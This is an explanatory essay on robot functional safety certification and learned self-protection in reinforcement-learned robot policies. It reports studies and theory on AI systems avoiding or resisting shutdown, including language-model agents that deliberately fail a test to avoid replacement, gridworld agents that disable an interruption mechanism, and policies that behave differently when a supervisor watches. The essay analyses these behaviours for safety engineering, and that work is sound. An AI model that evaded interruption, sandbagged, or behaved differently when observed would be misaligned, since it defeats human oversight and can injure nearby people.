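# Whether robot functional safety standards can cope with learned self-protection

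## How robots are certified and how they learn

Functional safety engineering deals with whether a robot's protective functions, such as stopping when someone comes close, work when people need them. A manufacturer has to show that these functions fail rarely enough. Developers have begun to replace the hand-written software that steers mobile robots with neural networks that learn by trial and error. A single robot can now combine learned steering with protective functions that must meet this requirement.

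A warehouse robot might carry bins from shelves to packing stations, with a laser scanner near the floor monitoring the space ahead. If a person steps into that space, the scanner signals a small dedicated computer, which cuts the drive and applies the brakes. The manufacturer has tested and documented this stopping system, and an outside laboratory may have checked it. But a neural network decides which aisle to take, how close to pass a worker, and when to slow down. Its developers trained it with a score for bins delivered, and every stop lowers that score. In principle, the network could therefore learn to avoid places where people tend to stop the robot. That would be instrumental self-protection, meaning behaviour that keeps a robot intact or running because this helps it earn reward for something else. Would the certified stop prevent harm from such a habit, and would anyone notice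 the habit while certifying the robot?

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association, put worldwide sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000 in 2025. Of these, 117,500 were for transport and logistics, the group that includes warehouse robots, according to the IFR's press release on the 2026 report, which LiveNews.co.nz published as *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The IFR bases these totals on a sample of 238 suppliers and does not scale them up to the whole industry.

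Humanoid sales were much smaller, at about 7,000 full-size machines (taller than 140 cm) in the same year. According to Reuters (2026), in *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, the IFR counts humanoids without legs but leaves out consumer and military models. The press release describes the 7,000 as intended for commercial work beyond research and entertainment, but the IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many of the buyers were research institutions or companies that use the robots to generate training data for AI. None of these totals shows how many of the robots run on learned software.

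### The basic terms of machine safety

The vocabulary comes from ISO 12100, the international standard for designing safe machinery. The 2010 edition still applied in mid-2026, but ISO was revising it and had published a draft, *Safety of machinery* (2025). BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) is a later draft, issued in July 2026. German users could comment on DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) until 14 September.

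ISO 12100 defines a *hazard* as a potential source of harm, meaning injury or damage to a person's health. A moving robot is a hazard even in an empty aisle. A worker who enters the aisle is exposed to the hazard, and this is a *hazardous situation*. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The standard does not cover damage to property, animals or the environment, so a robot that wrecks its own load without hurting anyone is a commercial problem.

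Designers follow a fixed sequence. They set the limits of the machine (what it is for, where it runs, who will be near it), list the hazards, estimate the risk of each, decide whether that risk is tolerable, and reduce it if not. They then repeat the sequence. They also have to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning uses they did not intend but could easily have predicted from how people behave. Sticking out a foot to make the robot stop would probably count. ISO warns designers against treating a short or empty accident record as a sign of low risk.

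A *protective measure* is anything that removes a hazard or reduces a risk. (The draft's preferred term is "risk reduction measure", but the older name is still common.) *Machine Safety*, a teaching text by Lundteigen (2026), sets out the order in which designers must consider these measures. They start with changes to the machine itself, such as a lower top speed, and then consider added safety devices, such as the scanner. They use warnings, training and personal protection for any remaining risk.

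*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control system doing its job. It covers a scanner, which can malfunction, but not a low top speed that results from a small motor. A *safety function* is a function whose failure can immediately raise the risk to people. Lundteigen stresses that it includes the whole chain: an input device (the scanner), a logic unit (the dedicated computer) and the devices that act (the brakes and the switches that cut drive power). A worn brake therefore makes the safety function poor even if the scanner is excellent. Engineers grade the whole chain with a performance level from a to e, where e is the most reliable, based on its average rate of dangerous failures per hour.

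The stop has to leave the machine in a *safe state*, a condition in which it no longer endangers anyone. For a wheeled robot on a level floor, standing still with the brakes on is usually safe. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect, so its safe state is harder to determine.

There are two kinds of safety stop, distinguished by who or what triggers them. ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the standard for driverless trucks and autonomous mobile robots, defines a *protective stop* as one triggered by a protective device, which may be a bumper that reacts to touch or a "virtual bumper" that detects people without contact. A virtual bumper can also make the truck slow down or change its path instead of stopping. After a protective stop, the truck may resume without human input once whatever stopped it has cleared.

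A person triggers an *emergency stop* with a single action, such as pressing a red button. It backs up the other safeguards rather than replacing them, because someone first has to notice the danger and reach the button. On a mobile robot, the button is usually on the robot itself, so the person has to get close to the machine to press it. ISO's *Robotics*, the 2025 standard for industrial robots, has separate requirements for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop that ends ordinary operation.

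Here, *interruption* means any way a person or an automatic device can halt or override the learned software. It includes a person taking over the controls and both kinds of safety stop.

### Three layers of standards

No single document covers a robot. European law on machinery sits at the centre, and Suva's *The universe of European standards for the safety of machinery* (2021), a factsheet from the Swiss accident insurer, pictures the standards in orbit around it. They come in three types, a scheme that ANSI, the American standards institute, also presents to its readers:

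- Type-A standards give general principles for all machinery. ISO 12100 is the one that matters here.
- Type-B standards deal with one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. Two of them, ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061, cover safety-related control systems. They overlap, and a manufacturer may choose either. Another, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops.
- Type-C standards set detailed requirements for one type of machine, such as driverless trucks (ISO 3691-4) or industrial robots (ISO 10218-1).

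A type-C standard takes precedence over the more general standards where they differ, so it matters which machine type a robot falls under. ISO 3691-4 does not cover the added hazards of trucks that work in public zones, and ISO refers their makers to ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition deals with personal care robots. ISO 10218-1 excludes service robots that the public can approach, as well as the mobility hazards of a robot arm mounted on a driverless truck. A warehouse robot with an arm therefore needs at least two type-C standards, one for the arm and one for the vehicle.

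A manufacturer with a new type of machine may find that no type-C standard covers it. Lundteigen explains that the manufacturer must then search the type-A and type-B standards for whatever applies. Humanoid makers face this difficulty, and the IFR's press release lists safety standards among the main obstacles to wider use of their machines.

### Who checks conformity

"Certified" can mean several things. In the EU, the manufacturer does much of the work. Under the 2006 Machinery Directive, it assesses the risks, builds the machine to the relevant standards and writes a user manual. An authorised person in the company then signs a declaration of conformity listing the standards used, and the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the machine. A new Machinery Regulation replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and adds rules, including some on machines that use AI.

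The manufacturer may also hire an independent assessor, often called a test house, to inspect the work. A *notified body* is an assessor designated by an EU country, and its code appears in the declaration. The law requires a notified body for some categories of machinery, but the manufacturer's own declaration can be enough for the rest, so two robots with the same mark may have had very different amounts of outside scrutiny.

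Lundteigen points out that a company can also legally become a machine builder if it changes how a purchased machine functions or joins several machines into one system. A warehouse operator that reworks its robots could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties.

### How a robot learns to move

A robot's *policy* maps what it senses to what it does. In a conventional robot, engineers write the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, they write a scoring rule instead, and a training algorithm finds the policy.

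Many times a second, the policy receives sensor readings and outputs an action, such as a forward speed and a turning rate. A training program then computes the *reward*, a number that is higher when the robot does better by the developers' rule. For the warehouse robot, the rule might add points for each delivery and subtract some for collisions and wasted energy. After many such steps, the algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

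The algorithm maximises total reward over time rather than immediate reward. A common form of that total is $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less. A robot can therefore learn to regularly take an action that earns nothing now because it leads to reward later. A detour round a crowded aisle is a harmless example.

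Training proceeds in *episodes*. Each is one attempt, from a starting position to some end point. *Termination* is an event that ends the attempt, such as reaching the goal, hitting a wall or falling over. The robot then receives no more points or penalties in that episode, so termination is a loss if the scoring rule would have awarded points for further steps, but an advantage if it would have penalized them. Many training programs treat a time limit differently. They end the run but add an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

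Most of this practice takes place in simulation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) observe in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that attempts on a real robot use up time, equipment and energy, and people often have to supervise them and reset the scene. In a simulator, thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once, and a fall does no damage. Developers then copy the trained network to the real machine. Real floors may be more or less slippery than simulated ones, and real sensors lag, so developers randomly vary friction, weight and delay during training to get a policy that copes with these differences. A simulated warehouse contains only what somebody put there, so if no simulated worker ever presses a stop button, the policy will have no experience of that when it is used in a real warehouse.

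A robot may or may not keep learning after delivery. In their survey, Gao and colleagues separate running a model from training it. A robot in operation can respond to new observations without any change to its parameters. A developer can also collect records from robots at work, train new parameters on them and send out an update, which in the survey's scheme needs validation before release. If a robot has a memory, it can store records or skills and act on them later, so its behaviour can change although its parameters have not. Continual learning from deployment is a recognised topic, with its own heading in *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory that has the same short title as the survey.

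Some newer robots take instructions in ordinary language. A *vision-language-action* policy receives camera images together with a sentence such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs robot actions. Developers typically train these policies on recorded demonstrations and may then add reinforcement learning. In another arrangement, a language model picks from a list of skills the robot already has, and other software carries them out. A robot can have several learned parts, such as a language model that selects the task and a separate policy that keeps the body upright.

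### Where the learned part usually sits

In the warehouse robot, the policy outputs a desired speed and direction, which an ordinary motion controller turns into motor commands. The safety controller runs alongside them and reads the scanner. When the scanner detects someone in the protective zone, the safety controller removes drive power and applies the brakes, regardless of the policy's output.

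Lundteigen explains that where the safety logic is part of the machine's general control system, ISO 13849 requires the manufacturer to show that other functions cannot block or delay it, either in normal operation or after a failure. Manufacturers often meet this requirement by running the safety logic on its own processor. If this is done well, no output from the neural network can prevent the brakes from engaging. This separation is usual but not universal. A manufacturer could put a learned component inside the safety function itself, such as a camera system that has learned to recognise people, and the network's mistakes would then be failures of the safety function.

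With the usual split between the safety controller and the learned policy, the policy receives only indirect evidence of a protective stop. It keeps sending motion commands while its sensors show that the robot is standing still. When the aisle clears and the safety controller restores power, the policy again determines which aisle the robot takes next, how far it stays from people, and whether its route passes a supervisor who repeatedly presses the emergency stop.

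## What counts as learned self-protection

Suppose a warehouse robot takes a longer route whenever a particular supervisor is on shift. An observer cannot tell from the route alone whether the robot is protecting itself. That also depends on how the habit arose and what reward it brought during training.

A behaviour counts as instrumental self-protection if it meets three conditions. It keeps the robot intact or running, for instance by making stops rarer or shorter. The robot learned it rather than following a rule an engineer wrote. And training strengthened it because a robot that stays intact or running gets more reward for something else, such as deliveries. The detour qualifies if passing the supervisor tended to lead to a stop, stops reduced the number of deliveries, and the training algorithm made the detour more likely as a result.

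### Behaviour that looks the same

Many robots drive back to a charger when the battery runs low. This keeps them running, but usually an engineer programmed the rule (below 20%, go to the dock) and the robot did not learn it through training.

Rewarded self-protection is learned, but the designers asked for it, for example by subtracting points for every fall. Instrumental self-protection can look identical in operation, so telling the two apart requires looking at the training code. Suppose a walking robot earns points only for distance, in a simulation where a fall ends the episode. It learns to stay upright because it can't cover any more distance after a fall, so its self-protection is instrumental. If the designers add a penalty for falling, staying upright is both rewarded and instrumental.

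Training for robustness can have a side effect that looks similar. Developers may shove a simulated robot at random so that the policy learns to recover its balance. The finished robot may then brace against a technician who is trying to hold it still. If the simulation contained no technicians, the policy was never rewarded for resisting one. It learned to recover from pushes, and a hand on the torso produces much the same sensor readings as a push.

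A malfunction can also keep a robot moving when it should have stopped. A scanner with a dirty window may miss a person, or a software fault may make the robot ignore a takeover command. Neither failure was learned through reward.

All of these can be equally dangerous to a person in the robot's way, but the difference matters when someone has to fix the problem. In the other cases, engineers can edit a rule, resize a penalty, change the simulated pushes or clean the scanner. Instrumental self-protection may involve no faulty code or broken part, because the robot learns it from the reward for doing its job.

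### Evasive and defensive behaviour

Whatever its origin, a behaviour can affect an interruption in two ways. *Evasive behaviour* makes an interruption less likely, as the detour does. *Defensive behaviour* resists an interruption already under way, for example by pulling against someone's grip.

People can easily mistake evasive behaviour for courtesy or good planning. A robot that keeps four metres away from its supervisor won't run into her, but she can no longer reach its emergency stop. Defensive behaviour uses motor force to resist a person or a command, and can injure someone directly. A policy has little scope for it once a separate safety controller has cut the drive power and applied the brakes, but has more during interruptions that leave the motors powered, such as a hand on the robot's arm or an operator steering by joystick.

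### Omohundro's chess robot

The usual reason for expecting learned self-protection goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), written for a 2008 conference, he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including one toward self-protection. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His example was a robot built to play chess. In the conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that the robot can't play chess once someone has turned it off. Actions that allow a shutdown therefore have very low value by the robot's own measure, so it will act to prevent one.

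The conclusion needs roughly five premises:

1. The system chooses actions by how well they serve a goal.
2. It achieves more of the goal if it keeps running.
3. Its choices reflect the effect of its actions on whether it keeps running.
4. Some available action makes a shutdown less likely, and costs less than it saves.
5. Nothing else in the goal counts heavily enough against that action.

These premises hold to varying degrees for the warehouse policy. It may pick actions without using a goal, but training reinforced habits that earned reward, which can have much the same result. More running time means more deliveries. The policy's choices can reflect the risk of a stop only if stops happened in training and depended on its actions. It can only choose speeds and turns, so it can take a detour but cannot rewrite its own software. Designers can deliberately make the last premise false, an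 exception Omohundro allows for with "unless".

Omohundro's more alarming predictions require a much more capable machine. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on his website, extends the chess example to a robot that believes a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, and so acquires the subgoal of stopping the roboticist permanently. That robot needs a model of another person's intentions, whereas a robot can learn a detour simply because one route earned more reward than another.

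### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It models the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and an agent's actions move it between states. An *optimal* policy is one that no other policy beats on total reward. The paper then counts how many reward functions would make avoiding shutdown optimal.

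Turner and colleagues count how often the optimal policy avoids shutdown when the same rewards are rearranged among final states. Suppose a robot can end up permanently switched off, at dock A or at dock B, and only that final state affects its long-run average reward. The values 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. "Switched off" gets the 3 in two of them, and in the other four the optimal policy avoids shutdown. With 99 docks, it avoids shutdown in 99% of the arrangements. The paper proves a general version of this for policies that maximise average reward, and applies it to Pac-Man. If the rules of the game stay the same but the scoring varies, staying alive is optimal under most scoring rules, because death leads to a single final state and survival leaves many others open.

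The "power" of the title is a measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward an agent can collect from state $s$ under reward function $R$. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Staying on is "power-seeking" in this sense, which is much milder than the everyday one.

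The shutdown theorem does not carry over easily to a trained robot. It concerns where a policy ends up permanently. Turner and colleagues note that a policy may still pass through a state temporarily, such as idling in the middle of a room. A protective stop that ends once the aisle is clear is such a pause, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a robot to avoid it. An emergency stop followed by removal from service is closer to what they model.

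The theorem also applies to optimal policies, and the paper notes that learned policies are rarely optimal and that robots seldom observe everything relevant. The theorem also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, although real designers try to choose good ones. The philosopher David Thorstad presses this point in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same counting argument then implies that most reward functions send the agent there, so the result depends heavily on the modeller's decision to represent shutdown as one state.

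Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to extend results about optimal agents to trained ones. They assume that training gives an agent a goal drawn at random from all the goals that fit its behaviour in training, and then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If a goal favours shutting down, swapping the value of the "off" state with that of a state the agent can revisit gives a goal that favours carrying on, because the agent can collect the revisitable state's value repeatedly and the "off" state's value only once. The new goal still fits the agent's behaviour in training, because the training data included neither state. If there are $n$ such revisitable states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when $n$ is 9.

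The proof requires that no reward is negative, that the agent gives later rewards nearly full weight, and that the new situation leads to none of the states the agent met in training. A warehouse robot would usually fail at least two of these requirements, because its reward includes penalties for collisions and wasted energy, and the simulated aisles it trains in are meant to resemble real ones.

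Researchers also disagree about how strong the tendency is. According to Clark (2026) in *The Veto Variable*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow concluded that an agent with randomly chosen desires has no better than even odds of making choices that promote its own survival. Clark replies that an early shutdown sets back any goal that takes time to achieve, whatever the odds across all possible goals. He concedes that this establishes an incentive but not its size, so it does not predict behaviour. That seems right. The question is simpler for robots because the developer already has the reward function and need not survey every possible one. If stops reduce deliveries and deliveries earn points, the robot has an incentive to avoid being stopped. Developers would need experiments to find out whether a policy acts on that incentive.

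### A test that leaves motives out

The experiment is to hold the task fixed, change only the chance or cost of an interruption, and see whether the behaviour changes.

In the cleanest version of the test, a developer trains two sets of policies in the same simulated warehouse with the same reward. For one set, the supervisor stops the robot on every second pass. For the other, she stands in the same spot but never stops it. Each set needs several policies because two training runs with identical settings can produce different habits. The developer then tests all the policies with the supervisor present but not stopping the robot. If only the policies from the first set take the detour, the stops during training produced it. A further variation keeps the stops in training but pauses the delivery clock while the robot stands still, so it loses no delivery time. If the detour disappears, the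 lost time caused it.

An assessor testing a finished robot can change only the situation, and the policy has to be able to sense the change. For example, the supervisor might stand with a hand near the stop button on some runs and with her arms full on others. Secretly raising the chance of a stop would not affect a policy that has stopped learning and has no cue to respond to. The assessor also has to compare what the robot does before any stop, since the stop itself changes the robot's behavior.

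Researchers have already made comparisons like this with AI agents that operate software. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*SURVIVAL*, 2026) tested agents built on 15 language models in simulated conversations where someone asks the agent to make a decision about itself. They define self-preservation as any behaviour that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, and they make no claim about intent. They found it in 26.4% of episodes. In some scenarios, they kept the decision the same and changed only who it would harm. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, but in only 5% when the score changed nothing.

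Another of their comparisons shows why the control matters. An agent had to mark which services should survive a cost cut. It wrongly protected itself in 51% of episodes, but it protected an ordinary software tool in 64%, so the first figure is not strong evidence of self-preservation. The equivalent control in the warehouse would be to replace the supervisor with a slow automatic door that causes the same delay. A policy that avoids both equally has learned to avoid delay, not the supervisor in particular, although its detour round her still meets the definition.

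A positive result does not show how the policy produces the behaviour. The same detour might come from a habit or a plan. With a habit, the robot turns left when it sees an orange vest ahead, without predicting anything. With a plan, it predicts that going straight on will end in a stop and picks another route. Giving the job of stopping the robot to someone in a blue vest can help distinguish the two, because a habit tied to orange vests should not carry over. But this test is not decisive, because a habit learned from sufficiently varied training would also carry over.

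The test also cannot distinguish instrumental from rewarded self-protection if the designers penalized stops, so the assessor would need to inspect the reward function. A hand-written route planner that avoids busy aisles could also pass the test without having learned anything. If the robot's behavior does not change, the result applies only to the cues the assessor tried.

### Some hard cases

A robot vacuum cleaner that docks itself to recharge is normally following a programmed routine. Docking would count as instrumental self-protection if the developers had rewarded the robot only for cleaning floors and it had learned in training to recharge because doing so let it clean more.

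A robot that steers round children who hit it is evasive if the children also block or halt it. The behaviour could have several origins, and a video of the robot would not show which one was responsible. Engineers may have written a rule to keep away from groups of small people, or they may have penalised impacts. The policy may instead have learned that time among children meant fewer deliveries, and only this last origin makes the behaviour instrumental.

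The legged robot that keeps its footing when someone grabs it is behaving defensively, because it resists being held. This is most likely a side effect of training for robustness. The same behavior would be instrumental if simulated people had grabbed the robot during training and ended its run, and policies that broke free had received more reward.

Suppose a robot slows down near people because safety stops delay it. This behavior fully meets the definition and is evasive, but most safety engineers would welcome it. Instrumental self-protection is therefore not harmful by definition. The same incentive could also lead a robot to skirt the edge of the scanner's zone at full speed. Which habit it learns depends on which earned more reward in training.

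### Small networks and the missing self

A small control network that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds can meet the definition of learned self-protection without any concept of itself or fear of the off switch. The definition requires only that runs with fewer interruptions earned more reward in training, and that the algorithm strengthened the actions that preceded that reward. "Self" refers only to the machine that keeps running. Zhang and colleagues take a similar view of their far larger models, and trace the incentive to the objective rather than to a survival instinct.

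The objection does limit what behavior to expect. Learning a link between orange vests and lost reward will not lead a network to new tactics, such as hiding the key to the maintenance room.

Zhang and colleagues describe four forms of self-preservation, which help show what a robot could still do without language. In the *open* form, the system argues, pleads or proposes alternatives. A policy that outputs only speeds and turning rates cannot do this, although a robot that talks through a language model could. The open form was the most common in their tests, appearing in 72% of self-preservation cases, so their overall rates are a poor guide to robots that only move.

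A robot can *delay* without using language. For example, a robot ordered to come in for maintenance could learn to make a few more deliveries on the way.

*Intervention* means acting on the mechanism that would remove the agent, and it can be very simple. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a toy warehouse in which an agent can only move up, down, left or right. Its path crosses a tile that halts it half the time, but it can disable the tile by first taking a longer route over a button. The policy with the highest reward uses the button. A real robot might do something comparable by parking with its emergency stop against a wall, which would be evasive. Pushing away a hand reaching for the stop would be defensive intervention.

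The *covert* form transfers least well. It includes false claims, filtered reports and deliberate underperformance, and Zhang and colleagues count a false statement only if the agent already had the correct information. A steering policy makes no statements, but it can behave differently when observed. In another of Leike and colleagues' toy worlds, taking a shortcut across a certain tile loses the agent points only when a supervisor is present, and the agent can sense whether she is. A policy that takes the shortcut only in her absence has learned when the penalty applies, without any intention to deceive. A supervisor who judged the policy by what she saw would still never learn of the shortcut.

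## What a robot safety certificate covers

To certify the warehouse robot, its manufacturer compiles a file that starts with how people will use the machine and ends with test results for each safety function. The manufacturer can complete most of that file without examining the neural network.

### Limits, hazards and risk

ISO 12100 begins with the limits of use. In a guide to its standard for personal care robots, ISO (2019) describes a household robot that fetches and carries things for elderly people. It is 1.5 m tall, weighs 150 kg, travels at up to 1 m/s and does nearly everything without human intervention. It may be used only on flat indoor floors without steps and with slopes of less than 5°, and it may not carry hazardous objects such as knives. According to the guide, these limits exclude some hazards and make the remaining ones easier to assess. For the warehouse robot, the limits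 might be level concrete, trained adult workers, a maximum load and a minimum aisle width.

The designers then list the hazards, usually using a checklist, such as a worker crushed against a rack, a falling load or a battery fire. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) assesses a mobile robot. Its entries include a robot that cannot stop during use, with an emergency stop button as the remedy, and an operator who loads the wrong program, with automatic braking as the remedy. Both entries start from something going wrong. A learned detour round a supervisor is harder to spot this way because every part of the robot is working.

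Analysts might find it with other methods. Gao and colleagues describe System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which the analyst takes each command in the system and asks what happens if it is missing, unsafe, badly timed or applied for the wrong duration. For the emergency stop, the analyst would ask why a supervisor might fail to press the button in time. One possible answer is that the robot keeps out of her reach, but the analyst still has to think of it. Gao and colleagues caution that the method cannot guarantee a complete model of the system.

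Next comes the risk estimate. The ISO guide's example uses four ratings:

- how severe the injury would be (slight or serious)
- how often people are exposed
- how likely the hazardous event is
- whether a person could notice it and get away in time

Together they give a risk index from 1 to 6, where 1 and 2 are low and 5 and 6 are high. The manufacturer decides which index is acceptable and normally justifies the decision in writing. If a lower top speed does not reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer might add a stop triggered by a scanner. That stop is a safety function, so it needs a performance level.

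### How reliable the stop has to be

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, gives a decision tree for the *required performance level* (PL), the grade a safety function must reach, based on severity, exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm. A loaded warehouse robot can break a leg, which is a serious injury, and workers share the aisles all day, so exposure is frequent. The tree gives PL d if workers can usually see the robot coming and step aside, and PL e if they can't. PL c would be enough if exposure were rare and workers had a good chance of stepping aside.

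Two of these ratings depend on how the robot drives. A policy that has learned to take blind corners quickly leaves people less time to step aside, and one that often routes the robot through busy aisles increases their exposure. A manufacturer can allow for this by assuming the worst case. But if it watched an early version of the policy and judged that workers could easily avoid the robot, the rating in the file depends on that version, and the manufacturer may not revisit it when the policy changes.

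A standard for a particular machine type may recommend a level. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, recommends levels for typical robots and divides each type into high-risk and low-risk versions. According to the ISO guide, these recommendations do not replace the manufacturer's own assessment. A robot that looks low-risk may need a high level, and a manufacturer who chooses a level below the recommended one should document substantial reasons.

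### Building and validating the stop

Under ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023), the manufacturer writes a safety requirements specification. For the scanner stop, this would set out what triggers it, how quickly the robot must stop and what must happen before it moves again. The design must then reach the required level, and whether it does depends largely on four properties of the hardware.

The *category* describes how the circuit is arranged. Categories B and 1 have a single channel, or path from sensor to brake, so one fault can disable the stop, though category 1 uses better-proven parts. Category 2 adds regular automatic tests of that channel. Category 3 typically has two channels, and the stop must still work after any single fault. In category 4, it must also work after undetected faults have accumulated.

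*Mean time to dangerous failure* is the average time before a channel fails in a way that could prevent the stop. ISO 13849-1 classes 30 to 100 years as high. The figure expresses a failure rate and does not mean that a part will last that long. A mean of 100 years, or 876,000 hours, corresponds to about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. That rate only meets PL c, so even a single channel with a mean of 100 years cannot reach PL d on its own.

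*Diagnostic coverage* is the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect. For example, a safety controller can command a relay to open and then check whether it did. ISO 13849-1 rates coverage from 90% to just under 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

A second channel also helps, but only if the two fail separately. A *common-cause failure* disables both at once, for example when a cabinet overheats or a voltage surge destroys two relays. If 2% of one channel's dangerous failures also disable the other, then at the rate above, shared causes alone would produce about $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ dangerous failures per hour, however rarely the channels fail independently. ISO 13849-1 therefore awards points for precautions such as separate wiring and different component designs, and requires a two-channel system to score at least 65 out of 100.

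The failure rates describe *random hardware failures*, such as a contact that welds shut or a brake spring that snaps. Engineers can't predict which robot will have one, but they can estimate how often they occur. A *systematic fault* comes from a mistake in the specification, design or software. If a programmer sets the scanner's field 30 cm too short, every robot with that software has the fault, and a failure rate per hour would be of little use in describing it. The standards deal with such mistakes through written requirements, reviews, coding rules and tests.

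Like a systematic fault, a learned detour is present in every copy of the policy. But reviewers find systematic faults by comparing the software's behavior with its specification, and the specification for a scanner stop doesn't cover which aisle the robot should take.

IEC 62061, the alternative to ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL) from 1 to 3. SIL 2 covers the same range of failure rates as PL d. IEC 62061 is based on IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. IEC 61508 covers the whole life of such a system, from the first hazard analysis to its removal from service. It sets targets for random failures and prescribes stricter development methods for higher levels. Makers of safety scanners and safety controllers often develop them to IEC 61508, and the robot manufacturer then uses the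 failure rate on the data sheet.

Finally, the manufacturer validates the function by showing that the finished system meets its specification. Part 2 of ISO 13849 lists faults to consider for common components. To test the stopping chain, an engineer might unplug one scanner channel, hold a relay closed or short two wires together, and check each time that the robot still stops or refuses to start.

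None of the grading is an exact science. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) published an article in 2014 that described control system standards as complex and "not necessarily scientific engineering documents". The 65-point threshold, for example, is an engineering convention, but it is useful because it gives a designer and an assessor the same list to debate.

### Adding up the failure rates

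Consider a stop triggered by person detection, with these illustrative rates of dangerous failure per hour: $8 \times 10^{-8}$ for the scanner, $1 \times 10^{-8}$ for the safety controller and $5 \times 10^{-8}$ for the brakes, including the switches that cut drive power. The stop needs all three, so the rates add:

$$8 \times 10^{-8} + 1 \times 10^{-8} + 5 \times 10^{-8} = 1.4 \times 10^{-7}$$

The total is the function's PFH, its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. PL c runs from $10^{-6}$ to just under $3 \times 10^{-6}$, PL d from $10^{-7}$ to just under $10^{-6}$, and PL e is anything lower, so the stop falls in the PL d band. The grade also requires that the circuit's structure and the development process be good enough. If the manufacturer fitted perfect brakes, the total would drop to $9 \times 10^{-8}$, which is in the PL e band, but a scanner rated only PL d would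 still limit the whole function to PL d.

One robot at this rate would have a dangerous failure about once in 7 million hours, or roughly 800 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year would have about 0.8 dangerous failures a year. A dangerous failure means that the stop would not work if someone needed it. Somebody gets hurt only if they are in the robot's path before the fault is found.

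The sum does not include the policy. If the manufacturer replaced a cautious policy with one that heads straight for people and brakes only when the scanner forces it to, the total would still be $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$, but the risk to workers would change. PFH measures failures per hour of operation, while a worker's risk also depends on how often the robot relies on the stop. If the scanner fails unnoticed, a robot that needs it a hundred times a shift will probably hit someone sooner than one that needs it once a week.

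### How far away the robot has to detect a person

A stop that never fails can still come too late. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance at which a safeguard must detect someone, traditionally written as

$$S = K \times T + C$$

$K$ is the speed at which the person approaches, $T$ is the time from detection until the dangerous movement ends, and $C$ allows for how far a body or arm can get past the detection zone before the sensor reacts. At the standard walking speed of 1,600 mm/s and a stopping time of 0.5 s, $K \times T$ is 800 mm. $C$ can be even larger, and in the 2010 edition it was 1,120 mm for someone walking into a horizontal scanner field 200 mm above the floor.

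In the 2024 edition, the formula is $S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$, according to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* by Pilz, a maker of safety equipment. The trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation says $D_{DS}$ is the former $C$. $Z$ covers further supplements, such as one for a sensor's measurement error. For a new machine, Pilz says engineers may calculate $T$ or measure it ten times and take the longest result.

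The 800 mm distance accounts only for the person's movement towards the hazard. A robot driving towards her also closes the gap. Suppose it travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.3 s. It covers 200 mm before the brakes engage and 150 mm while braking, so the distance rises from 800 to 1,150 mm before any allowance. At 2 m/s with the same brakes, the robot needs 0.6 s to brake and covers 1,000 mm in total. The person walks 1,280 mm in the 0.8 s it takes the robot to react and stop, so the distance rises to 2,280 mm, about twice the distance at 1 m/s.

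The 2024 edition accounts for this with a separate clause on the approach speed of mobile machinery (ISO, 2024). ISO's list of changes also includes a calculation of a changing separation distance for mobile machines, where people may approach from any direction. Many mobile robots carry a scanner with several protective fields, and the safety controller switches to a longer field as the robot speeds up. The policy can command a higher speed, but the robot then needs more clear floor ahead.

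The calculation only holds if the scanner detects the person at distance $S$. If a worker steps out from behind a rack 600 mm in front of the robot, the robot may hit her even if every part of the stop works perfectly. A site can reduce this danger with mirrors, barriers or slow zones, but a learned policy can increase it by driving close to the racks, which may well shorten routes and so earn reward.

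### The standards for particular robots

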